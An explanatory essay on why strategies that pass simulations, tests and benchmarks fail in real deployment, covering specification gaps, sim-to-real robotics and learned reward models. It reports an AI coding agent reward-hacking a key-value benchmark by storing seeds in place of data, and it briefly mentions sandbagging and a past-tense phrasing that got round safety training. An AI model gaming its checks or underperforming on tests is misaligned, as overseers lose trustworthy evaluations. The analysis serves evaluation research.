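# Why strategies that succeed in simulations, tests and focus groups fail in the real world

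## What a test or simulation stands in for

People often have to commit to a course of action before they can safely try it. A robot may break, a drug may harm patients, and nobody can rehearse a war. So they first use a substitute, such as a simulated kitchen, a set of exam questions or a panel of shoppers. A *proxy evaluation* is any measurement that takes the place of performance in real use. *Deployment* is use with real users, conditions and consequences. A *strategy* is whatever is being tested, such as a robot controller, an AI model, a product, a trading rule or a battle plan. Strategies that do well in a proxy evaluation often do worse in deployment, and some fail outright.

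This can happen even when the test looks too simple to cheat. A key-value store is a basic database in which a program saves a value under a key and later uses that key to retrieve it. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of AI coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs) to produce a complete store for one particular workload. They chose key-value stores partly because correctness is easy to check. A read must return the bytes that the last write supplied, so there seemed to be no room for an agent to fake improvements.

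After about 12 rounds without progress, the number of requests the store handled per second jumped roughly sixfold, and the correctness checks still passed. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answers reads. The benchmark computes each value from the key and a small seed instead of using customer data, and the agent's store kept only a 16-byte seed per key and recomputed the value at every read. One of the team's sample specifications shows why this is faster. It has 250 million values of 100 bytes each and a memory budget of 8 GB. The values total 25 GB, so most would have to sit on disk, while the seeds total 4 GB and fit in memory. The store would lose a customer's photographs, because they can't be recomputed from a seed.

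### The two-gap framework

Four months later, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) generalized the case into a six-part framework explaining why software that passes its tests still fails.

| Part | Meaning | In the key-value case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (I) | What the responsible people want | Keep whatever data customers hand over |
| Requirements (R) | What they wrote down | A read returns the last value written; high throughput |
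| Real world (W) | Everything the program will meet in use | Arbitrary data |
| Environment model (M) | The conditions that the test includes or assumes | Values computed from a key and a seed |
| Implementation (P) | The code under test | The store that keeps only seeds |
| Evaluator (E) | The procedure that decides between pass and fail | Correctness checks and a speed measurement |

The evaluator checks the implementation (P) against the requirements (R) under a model of the environment (M), which Krentsel and colleagues write as E(P, R, M) = pass. The formula leaves out what people want (I) and the real environment (W). The *requirement gap* is the difference between R and I, or more broadly between what a test rewards and what people want. The *model gap* is the difference between M and W. It may be as simple as a distribution shift, where the test contains a different mix of cases than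 real use does.

The fake store depended on both gaps. Realistic data in the benchmark would have narrowed the model gap, but the requirement to store things would still have been unwritten. If only that requirement had been written down, the benchmark could not have checked whether the store met it, because its values would still have been predictable.

Either gap can also do damage alone. Krentsel and colleagues cite an optimizer that was meant to balance the load among the "experts", or specialised parts, of a neural network. It improved its score by sending some of them no work. The test conditions were realistic enough, but the objective did not require every expert to be used. The model gap shows more clearly in another store from Liu and colleagues, which they tested on a record of requests from Meta. The keys in that record were closely packed whole numbers, and the agent used each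 key directly as a position in memory, without the usual machinery for scattered keys. Text keys would have broken the store. Liu and colleagues add that if a deployment does have closely packed numbers for keys, this should be written into the specification, and the same code then becomes a legitimate specialisation.

A *false acceptance* is a strategy that passes its test but would fail under some real condition. It may do no harm, because that condition may never arise. A deployed program can also go wrong without a false acceptance, for example if it runs properly for months and then a driver update takes away some of the memory it depends on. Krentsel and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* only for false acceptances that an optimizer arrives at because a gap raises the score. The seed-keeping store is an example of reward hacking.

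A formal proof would not have ruled out that store. A machine-checked proof establishes that P satisfies R on every execution that M allows. In the benchmark's environment, every value comes from a key and a seed, so each read from the store does return the last value written, and a proof checker could accept a proof of this. A proof can, however, close a third gap, which lies inside the test. Ordinary tests try only some of the executions that M allows, so the evaluator may pass a program that breaks the requirements on one of the others. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Software teams have closed it for some real systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4.

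Even if a program were proved correct against a formal description of the whole real world, that description would be another environment model, and somebody would still have to check it against the world. Intent is no easier to specify, because people recognise bad behaviour more readily than they can state the rule against it. When Liu and colleagues specified a memory budget of 8 GB, an agent produced a store that used 8.0 GB while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. The specification didn't mention spare memory because any engineer would have left some.

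Both gaps can close completely, but only in small, closed systems. An 8-bit adder, for example, takes two numbers from 0 to 255 and must return their sum modulo 256. The requirement fits in one line, and a test can cover all 65,536 possible input pairs. The gaps close only for correct addition, and heat tolerance and timing would each need their own requirement and model.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe four gaps instead, but come to the same view of these two. Verification can show that a program conforms to its specification. They leave the question of whether the specification and the assumed environment were right to human approval and evidence from the running system.

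The impossibility argument is close to true by definition, since anything anyone records counts as part of R or M. That makes it hard to dispute, but it also means that someone has to take measurements to find out how large a gap is in a particular case and whether it matters there.

### Errors of level and errors of ranking

Write J_M(s) for the score of a strategy s in the model, meaning the proxy evaluation, and J_W(s) for its score in the world. The *transfer gap* is

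J_M(s) − J_W(s)

and it is positive when the proxy evaluation was too optimistic. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated tests for a surgical robot, averages this difference over the strategies under test and calls the result mean bias error.

The transfer gap reflects the requirement gap only when J scores real-world performance by what people want. If J counted only requests per second, the fake key-value store might have a transfer gap near zero, because it could return wrong answers in deployment as fast as it returned right ones in the benchmark.

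Suppose strategies A and B score 90 and 80 in simulation, and 60 and 50 in use. Each has a transfer gap of 30. The simulation was far off on the *level* of performance, but anyone who used it to choose between the two chose correctly. Now suppose that A scores 50 in use and B scores 60. The gaps are 40 and 20, so the average is still 30, yet whoever trusted the simulation has picked the worse strategy. This is an error of *ranking*, and the average gap gives no sign of it. The general relation is

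J_W(A) − J_W(B) = [J_M(A) − J_M(B)] − [gap(A) − gap(B)]

A's real lead over B is its simulated lead minus the difference between their gaps, where a strategy's gap is its simulated result minus its real result. If A leads by 10 points in the simulation, it also leads in reality as long as its gap exceeds B's by less than 10 points. A simulator that overstates every strategy's result by the same amount doesn't change their order.

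Which error matters depends on the decision. To pick the better of two candidates, the simulation only has to rank them correctly. Deciding whether a candidate is good enough to release requires accurate scores. If the pass mark were 75, both A and B would pass in simulation and fall short in use. When the top scorer is picked from a long list, the selection effect also inflates its score, even if the simulator has no particular fault.

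Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, tested how well simulation predicts the success rates of two-armed robots and which of two controllers performs better. They reconstructed three real scenes in simulation and made nine comparisons of the controllers across these scenes and three tasks, such as putting a pen into a box. Simulated success rates differed from the real ones by about 31 percentage points on average, but the controller that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot in eight of the nine comparisons.

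In the ninth comparison, the first controller succeeded in 40% of real trials and 37.5% of simulated ones, while the second succeeded in 35% of real trials and 73.75% of simulated ones. The simulation therefore reversed their order. But each controller had only 20 real trials, so the first had eight successes and the second had seven. One more successful grasp by the second would have produced a tie. The simulation clearly overstated the second controller's success rate, by almost 39 points in these trials, but the real results are too close to show whether it ranked the pair wrongly. Nine comparisons are also a small sample for estimating how often a simulated ranking holds.

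Simulator rankings were a much worse guide to real performance at a 2018 contest for miniature self-driving cars. *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018* (2019) reports that the contest's software platform had included a working lane-following program since 2016. That program did poorly in the contest's simulator, and the programs that did well there did not work on the real hardware. Most competitors had done most of their development in simulation, so they were relying on scores that favoured the wrong programs. The organisers had no measure of the gap between simulated and real performance at the time, and the paper gives no figures for it.

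### Which way the gap runs

The people who build a demonstration usually also choose its conditions, which widens the transfer gap. In 2016 the safety researcher David Woods named this problem *Doyle's catch*, after the control engineer John Doyle. Woods wrote that powerful simulation and prototyping tools have made it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". The real world is "typically far from idealized", so a system must be robust enough to "close the gap between demonstration and the real thing".

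The remark about easy demonstrations comes word for word from Alderson and Doyle (2010), *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, where it leads into a complaint that engineers are much better at building and deploying connected devices than at predicting how the devices will behave together. Alderson and Doyle argue that getting something to work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working under disturbance. They also insist that robustness always means robustness of some property to a particular set of disturbances. The Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup flight computer that protected against broken hardware but not against a software fault that both computers shared. On the rocket's maiden flight, both computers crashed within moments of each other because of such a fault, in code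 left over from Ariane 4 that was unnecessary for that phase of the flight.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the broadest assessment for general-purpose AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They conclude that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They write that tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Like Krentsel and colleagues, they call this an "evaluation gap", but they mean the whole difference between test and use, not only the part that a proof can close.

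Bengio and colleagues trace the problem to several sources. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they claim to measure. A multiple-choice format, for example, lets a model reach right answers by shortcuts. Other benchmarks miss harms that arise only when people use the model. In one study they cite, language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Test designers also cannot foresee every input. Putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get round some models' safety training. These separate findings concern particular models and do not show how large the gap between test results and real-world behaviour usually is.

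A test can understate real-world performance as well as overstate it. The same assessment describes experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging, so a test could underestimate a dangerous ability. Simulators can also understate performance for more ordinary reasons. In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a robot's workspace from a short video and ran three controllers on two tasks, both in the reconstruction and on the real robot. The success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation in five of the six cases and the same in the sixth. The simulation ranked the three controllers correctly on both tasks. With 15 trials per controller and task, 7 to 14 points amounts to one or two trials, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, although simulated success was never higher than real success.

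Pessimistic errors are harder to find than optimistic ones. When a strategy passes its test and then fails, people can see the failure. A good strategy that fails an over-strict test is usually never deployed, so nobody learns how well it would have done.

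## Errors in simulated worlds and how they add up

A robot controller is a program that reads a machine's sensors and sends commands to its motors, often dozens of times a second. Engineers like to train controllers in simulation, because a simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking anything. Training repeats one loop:

1. The simulator produces the current sensor readings, such as a camera image and the angle of each joint.
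2. The controller, usually a neural network, turns the readings into a motor command.
3. A physics engine calculates where the robot and the objects around it will be a fraction of a second later.
4. A reward function gives points for progress, for example for moving a cup closer to a shelf.

After many attempts, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to make commands that led to high total scores more likely. When the scores level off, the engineers copy the network to the real robot, where real cameras and motors replace the simulated ones.

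A real robot doesn't move quite as it did in simulation. Most physics engines treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified shapes, which leaves out how a sponge compresses or a rubber fingertip grips. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands that grasp by force, explains that this trades accuracy for computing speed. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that engines also check for contact only at separate time steps, so a fast-moving finger may already be inside a cup when the engine detects a touch. Real motors respond late, have limited torque and lose some motion to play between the gears. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, simulation faults like these can produce motion that looks right but is physically wrong.

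Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. A simulator can give the controller the exact position of every object, which no camera can do. Engineers often add random noise to compensate, but real sensor noise depends on the situation and persists from one moment to the next, so a controller exposed only to the simpler simulated noise may fail.

One such error rarely ruins a task, but it can lead to others. If the gripper closes a few hundredths of a second late, for example, it may nudge the cup instead of grasping it. The controller must then act from a position that was rare or absent in its training, so its next command is likely to be worse, and the one after that worse still.

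### The simulation lemma

In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a limit on how much these errors can add up, now known as the simulation lemma. It applies to one fixed strategy run in two worlds, a model M and the real world W. In each world the strategy moves from state to state, where a state describes everything relevant at that moment, and collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from there on. It is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

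Let ε be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make the model right. If a grasp holds 95% of the time in the simulator and 94% of the time in reality, and otherwise slips, then ε is 0.01. Assume for simplicity that the model gets the rewards right. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow:

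V_M(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P_M(s′|s) V_M(s′)

V_W(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P_W(s′|s) V_W(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward. The rest splits into two parts:

V_M(s) − V_W(s) = γ Σ [P_M(s′|s) − P_W(s′|s)] V_M(s′) + γ Σ P_W(s′|s) [V_M(s′) − V_W(s′)]

The first sum is the damage from one wrong step. At most ε of the probability goes to the wrong states, and no state is worth more than 1/(1−γ), so this part is at most γε/(1−γ). The second sum is the error that remains from the next state onwards. If D stands for the largest value error in any state, this part is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma:

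D ≤ γε/(1−γ)²

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because the simulator can be wrong at about that many steps, and each error can spoil about that many later rewards. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. For γ = 0.99 it is 99 out of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about a simulator that is 99% right at every step. At that γ, the factor is 100 steps, which a robot that takes 50 commands a second gets through in two seconds.

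The second figure overstates even the worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the usual proof charges a fresh ε at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They instead tracked how much the two worlds still overlap. After t steps at least (1−ε)^t of the probability agrees, and the bound becomes

D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

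This gives 0.83 out of 10 for γ = 0.9 and 49.7 out of 100 for γ = 0.99. The bound can't be tightened, because some pairs of worlds reach it exactly. For example, suppose a walking robot earns 1 point for every step it stays on its feet. It never falls in the simulator, but on the real floor it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up again. With γ = 0.99, its simulated value is 100 and its real value is about 50.3.

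In most tasks, errors do less damage than this. A robot that drops a cup can often pick it up again, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Errors also do no harm in states that the strategy never reaches. A kitchen simulator can model boiling water very badly and still be a good test for a robot that only stacks plates. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a version of the lemma that replaces the largest error with the average error over the states and actions that the strategy encounters in the model, with an extra factor of two.

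The lemma applies to a fixed strategy, but training chooses one. Lobel and Parr also show that the best strategy in the model falls short of the best real-world strategy by at most twice the value error when both are used in the real world. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that limit is 99.5 points out of 100.

### How optimisation finds the faults

Training also changes which states the controller visits. If a fault in the simulator gives a high reward to some odd movement, the learning algorithm will push the controller towards that movement, and so into the part of the simulation least like reality. A simulator may therefore be badly wrong for the controller that training produces, even if it was accurate for every controller its builders tried by hand.

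*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who breed programs or simulated animals by having a computer copy the highest-scoring candidates with random changes, score the copies and repeat. In the 1990s, Karl Sims bred block-shaped creatures to swim. His simulator calculated motion with a simple method that was accurate at ordinary speeds but built up errors when body parts moved fast. Creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly gained energy from those errors and swam at impossible speeds.

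A later project evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Selection soon favoured robots with only a few cells. Their time steps were so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them back up. The repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers had to add damping, raise the minimum number of cells and change how the simulator calculated the time step.

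Fixing one fault may only expose the next. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had checked thoroughly. The search placed all the atoms on the same point. The physicists ruled that out, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. In another case, a program for braking landing aircraft produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded them as zero.

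These are all model gaps, since the physics was wrong. Sims also met a requirement gap when he rewarded average speed over the ground and tall, stiff creatures evolved that simply fell over. The falls were physically realistic, but he had wanted the creatures to walk. Lehman and colleagues' collection shows that people can miss faults in simulators they wrote themselves, and that a sudden, nearly perfect score is a reason to watch what the strategy is doing. It can't show how often optimisation ends in a simulator fault, because they chose 32 stories from 90 submissions and were looking for surprises.

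### Randomising the simulator or fitting it to reality

One response is to vary the simulated world. In *domain randomisation*, engineers draw new values for properties such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting at the start of each training attempt. The controller has to cope with the whole range, which engineers hope includes real conditions. Randomisation also makes it harder for the controller to exploit a simulator fault with a trick that works only at one exact setting.

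Researchers have added randomness to simulations to help robots cope with the real world since at least 1995, when Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of noise. Behaviour carried over to the real robot best when the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, close enough for a robot to grasp them.

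Randomisation reduces performance as well as using computing time. Suppose a two-fingered gripper must lift a cup that weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams). Each finger has to press with at least 3/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 1.0, 1.5 newtons is enough. A controller that can't measure how slippery the cup is and must also succeed at μ = 0.2 has to press with 7.5 newtons every time, and may crush a paper cup that a gentler grip would have held. Training on a narrower range of friction values avoids this, but the range may exclude the cup's real friction. Randomisation also covers only what the engineers thought to vary. If the simulator leaves out gear play, for example, varying the friction won't add it.

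The other approach is to fit the simulator to the machine, which engineers call *system identification*. They send the same sequence of commands to the real and simulated robots, compare the motions, and adjust masses, friction and motor settings until the two agree. *Physical AI* (2026), a guide to the field's techniques, recommends this replay for finding errors in motion. For errors in what the robot perceives, it recommends comparing camera and sensor data from matching states. It also lists a fault that neither method fixes, in which the simulator counts an attempt as a success when it would fail in reality. Engineers can correct this by checking the success rule against physical outcomes and rewriting it.

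Fitting a simulator requires a real robot, staff time and fresh measurements when parts wear or somebody changes the gripper. The data also limit what the simulator can predict reliably. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second form of the simulation lemma for models learned from recordings. Its error bound has one term for the model's inaccuracy and another for how far the strategy under test departs from the one that produced the recordings. A simulator fitted to slow, careful movements may work very well for controllers that move that way but be unreliable for a fast one. Since training tends to move a controller away from the recorded behaviour, engineers may have to collect new data and refit the simulator after each round of training.

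### The same controllers in simulation and in reality

A robotics team can't determine from this theory alone how good its own simulator is, so someone has to run the same controllers in the simulator and on real robots. Most recent comparisons use *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models learn largely from recordings of people steering robots, so the simulator is often used to test them rather than train them.

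*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulated benchmarks with a real robot arm. Five controllers attempted nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana into a box, in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout of the table, the wording of the instruction or the objects to handle, and ranked the controllers under each kind of change. A rank correlation of 1 means that simulation and reality gave the same order, and 0 means that the orders were unrelated. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) also reflects how far apart the misranked controllers were in reality. To calculate it, the researchers compared each controller with those that the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, and found the largest real difference in success rate. They then averaged these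 differences across all the controllers.

| Simulator | Average rank correlation | Average MMRV | Kinds of change for which it identified the best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 | 2 of 3 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 | 3 of 4 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 | 3 of 4 |

The averages hide large differences between kinds of change. VLA-Arena ranked the controllers in exactly their real order when the wording of instructions changed, but its ranking had no relation to the real one when the lighting and image quality changed. The last column is also less impressive than it looks, because VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked the same controller, π0.5, first under every kind of change, and it really was best under three of the four. Picking π0.5 every time without a simulator would have done equally well. With only five real runs per controller, task and kind of change, some of the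 real rankings may also be wrong.

The same study found that a little training inside the simulator made REALM's results match the real robot's more closely. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best overall match. After twenty, the controllers' weak points in simulation matched their real ones less well than with no extra training. This is probably because they had adapted to the simulator's narrow set of scenes, so changes such as reworded instructions no longer affected them there but still did in reality.

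Some newer simulators replace physics equations with a video-generation model, which takes the robot's intended movements and predicts what its cameras will see next. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested eight versions of a controller this way on five two-armed tasks and checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved. The team also edited the scenes to add distracting toys, new backgrounds and unfamiliar objects. For the strongest version, predicted and real success across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. Comparing versions on unfamiliar objects was harder because all of them did badly.

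*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports the opposite error, with controllers scoring slightly higher in the learned simulator than in reality on four tasks. The two sets of scores still rose and fell together. The 20 starting positions for each task came from the same range as the simulator's training data, which is the easiest case for the simulator. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports the closest agreement of these studies, a correlation of 0.989 between simulated scores and a real-world leaderboard of eight controllers. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four controllers on three tasks.

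Such figures sound like permission to let the simulator choose. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, worked out how much a team could lose by doing so. If K controllers have a correlation of r between simulated and real success, and the team uses the simulator's favourite on each task, the average loss against the best choices is at most

√(K(1−r²)/2)

For RoboWorld's eight controllers and correlation of 0.989, the formula rules out only losses above about 30% of the scoring scale. A correlation can be high because the simulator separates good controllers from terrible ones, or easy tasks from hard ones, even if it misranks the few best controllers. With five controllers, a correlation must reach about 0.9995 to guarantee a loss of no more than five percentage points. None of the 51 correlations Viola collected from eleven robot papers guaranteed this. The MMRV did in 7 of the 48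 cases where it was reported, because it measures misrankings in the same unit as the loss.

These are worst cases, like the simulation lemma, and the actual losses were mostly much smaller. Viola lists seven comparisons of a simulator with real trials for which the full results are public. In six, the controller with the best simulated average also had the best real average. In the seventh, its real average was 8.7 points below the best. Choosing a controller separately for each task was riskier. In one comparison, choosing by SIMPLER's results lost 41.5 points per task, while using the controller with the best real average for every task would have lost 25.5. Each comparison involves only three to six controllers, and the real success rates also have sampling error.

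Simulators have a fair record at picking one good controller from a handful, but a poorer one at finer choices and at predicting success rates. There is still little evidence on unusual scenes, partly because collecting it is laborious. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark that turns videos of robots into simulated scenes, tested only one task in the real world, putting a carrot on a plate, with three controllers. Two succeeded in both simulation and reality, and one failed in both. A wider check would have meant rebuilding the objects, textures and camera positions from the videos by hand.

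### From the laboratory to a car factory

A test on a real robot in a laboratory is also a proxy evaluation, because a factory has different lighting, parts and pace. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026), reports that in tests the success rate rose from 0% with the previous model to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and placing it on a table, and from 0% to only 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

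The model also controlled a humanoid robot from Apptronik on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that it succeeded 96% of the time. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that after a few weeks of additional training, performance dropped only slightly in the move to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

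This is good evidence that a current model can do a real factory job. It is weaker evidence about the size of the transfer gap, because Google DeepMind called the project a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the robot worked or how fast the line ran. A 96% success rate could come from 48 successes in 50 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, or from 480 in 500, which is compatible with a true rate no lower than about 94%. Cardenas's slight drop has no published figure either.

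## When a lower loss does not mean better decisions

A robot trial ends in success or failure, but long before the trial, engineers judge a model by a *loss function*, a rule that turns the difference between the model's output and the right answer into a number. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss. Engineers then compare models by their average loss on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. This average gives every example the same weight, although some examples usually matter more than others to the people who use the model.

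Suppose two models forecast a river's level on 1,000 days, and the loss is the size of the error in metres. On ten of those days the river rises half a metre above the town's flood wall. Model A is off by 0.1 metres every day, so its average loss is 0.1. Model B is off by only 0.05 metres on the 990 ordinary days, but it puts the ten floods a full metre too low. Its average loss is

(990 × 0.05 + 10 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.0595

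B has the lower loss but misses all ten floods, while A catches every one. Even if the 1,000 days are a fair sample of the river's behaviour, there is a requirement gap, because the loss measures accuracy on an average day and the town wants flood warnings.

Squaring each error before averaging penalizes large misses more heavily and puts A ahead, with 0.0100 against 0.0125 for B. But if the record had seven floods instead of ten, B would be ahead again. Giving flood days more weight is more reliable. If each flood day counts w times, A's absolute errors add up to 99 + w and B's to 49.5 + 10w, so A has the lower total whenever w is above 5.5. But someone has to choose that weight and know beforehand which days the town will care about.

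### Accurate models and poor controllers

Robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings have the same problem. This approach is called *model-based reinforcement learning*, and it usually works like this:

1. The robot records what happened after each of its commands.
2. A neural network learns from the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and command. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to what actually happened.
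3. A planner tries out many sequences of commands in the learned model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.
4. The robot carries out the first command of that sequence, and the planner starts again.

The loss in the second step does not include the reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem of optimising one objective in the hope that another, often uncorrelated, will also improve. They trained many models for two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. For each model, they compared the accuracy of its one-step predictions with the reward a planner earned using it.

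Better predictions did not always bring more reward. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, models that predicted better tended to earn more reward when the test data came from expert runs, but this link almost disappeared when the data covered the whole range of positions and speeds. A competent controller keeps the pole nearly upright, so predicting a falling pole more accurately lowers the loss without helping the controller much. Lambert and colleagues also searched for small changes to a good model that would hurt the planner. They found a version that still predicted well on average, but the planner balanced the pole much worse when using it.

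*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that training usually minimises the error of a single prediction, but a planner chains many predictions together, so small errors accumulate, as they do in a simulator.

Lambert and colleagues' first remedy was to count training examples more heavily if they were close to a good controller's path. Researchers have since proposed many others, which *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts into families. Some of these change what the model has to get right. A *value-equivalent* model doesn't have to predict the next state, as long as it gives the right values for the actions under consideration. DeepMind's MuZero (2019), which plays chess, Go and video games, learned a model of this kind. The company trained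 it to predict rewards, good moves and the likely outcome, but not to reproduce the board. Other methods calculate how each weight in the model affects the planner's final reward and adjust the weights to increase it.

Decision-makers outside robotics can use a similar loss. Suppose two roads really take 20 and 22 minutes. One forecast is 30 and 32 minutes, and another is 21.5 and 21. The second forecast is far more accurate, but a driver who follows it takes the slower road. A loss that counts only the minutes wasted by the driver's choice is 0 for the first forecast and 2 for the second. In 2017 Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas developed a way to train forecasting models on this kind of loss.

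But a model trained for one decision can be poor for another. The first forecast is useless to someone who has to catch a train in 25 minutes. For the same reason, *Efficient Adaptation* treats a narrowly accurate model as tolerable for a robot with a single fixed task, but as a serious weakness when the environment changes.

### Low error with high regret

People often can't write down a reward function for what they want. They may instead train a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour, and then train a strategy to score highly on it, as chatbot developers routinely do. The reward model's loss is low if it agrees with the judgements in its data, but the developers want a good strategy. *Regret* measures how far the strategy falls short of the best possible one under the true reward.

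In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible action. They also proved that for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions exist where a reward model can reach that error and still lead to high regret.

A chatbot that gives a single reply shows how low average error and high regret can occur together. Suppose the best reply is worth 0.9, a harmful one is worth 0, and the harmful reply makes up one in 10,000 of the rated examples. A reward model that scores every other reply perfectly but scores the harmful one 1 instead of 0 has an average error of only 0.0001. A chatbot that maximises this learned reward will give the harmful reply every time, so its regret is 0.9, the largest possible.

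The guarantee comes from the same arithmetic. For the chatbot to prefer a worse reply, the reward model's errors on that reply and on the best one must together be at least as large as the real difference between them, which is the regret. If each reply makes up at least a share p of the data, those two errors add at least p × regret to the average error ε. Therefore

regret ≤ ε/p

When p = 0.0001, keeping regret to 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.00001, a tenth of the error in the example. The requirement is even stricter in tasks with many steps, because an error can reduce the reward at every step.

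More generally, the guarantee fails if some strategy has high regret and its actions make up less than ε of the data. Better data collection may not be able to prevent this in a large environment. If there are more than 100 harmful strategies with no actions in common, at least one must make up less than 1% of any data set. A reward model with an average error of 1% can then be completely wrong about that strategy.

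Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour, which discourages replies that the original rarely gave. Fluri and colleagues showed that the problem can persist despite this penalty. Suppose the original chatbot gave the harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the penalty weight is 0.1. The harmful reply will still make up half of the output if its learned reward exceeds that of the others by about 0.92, which is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 10,000. A learned reward of about 1.8 would be enough, yet raise the reward model's average error only to about 0.0002.

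These results describe the worst reward model possible at a given level of error, and training may well produce a better one. If the optimiser does exploit errors in the reward model, the result is reward hacking. Developers can reduce the risk by collecting new judgements of the trained strategy's behaviour and retraining the reward model on them, much as engineers refit a simulator.

### Equal scores and different models

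Two models can have the same loss and still behave very differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores, and shows that such models can behave differently once deployed.

One of their illustrations is an epidemic. In the standard equations, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infected people recover at a rate of δ a day. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − δ, so the first weeks of data reveal only the difference between the two numbers. Take β = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, or β = 0.6 and δ = 0.4. Both pairs give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early data equally well. The share of people infected at the peak is

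1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β/δ

which is 30% for the first pair and 6% for the second. More data from the same early weeks would hardly help a hospital choose between them.

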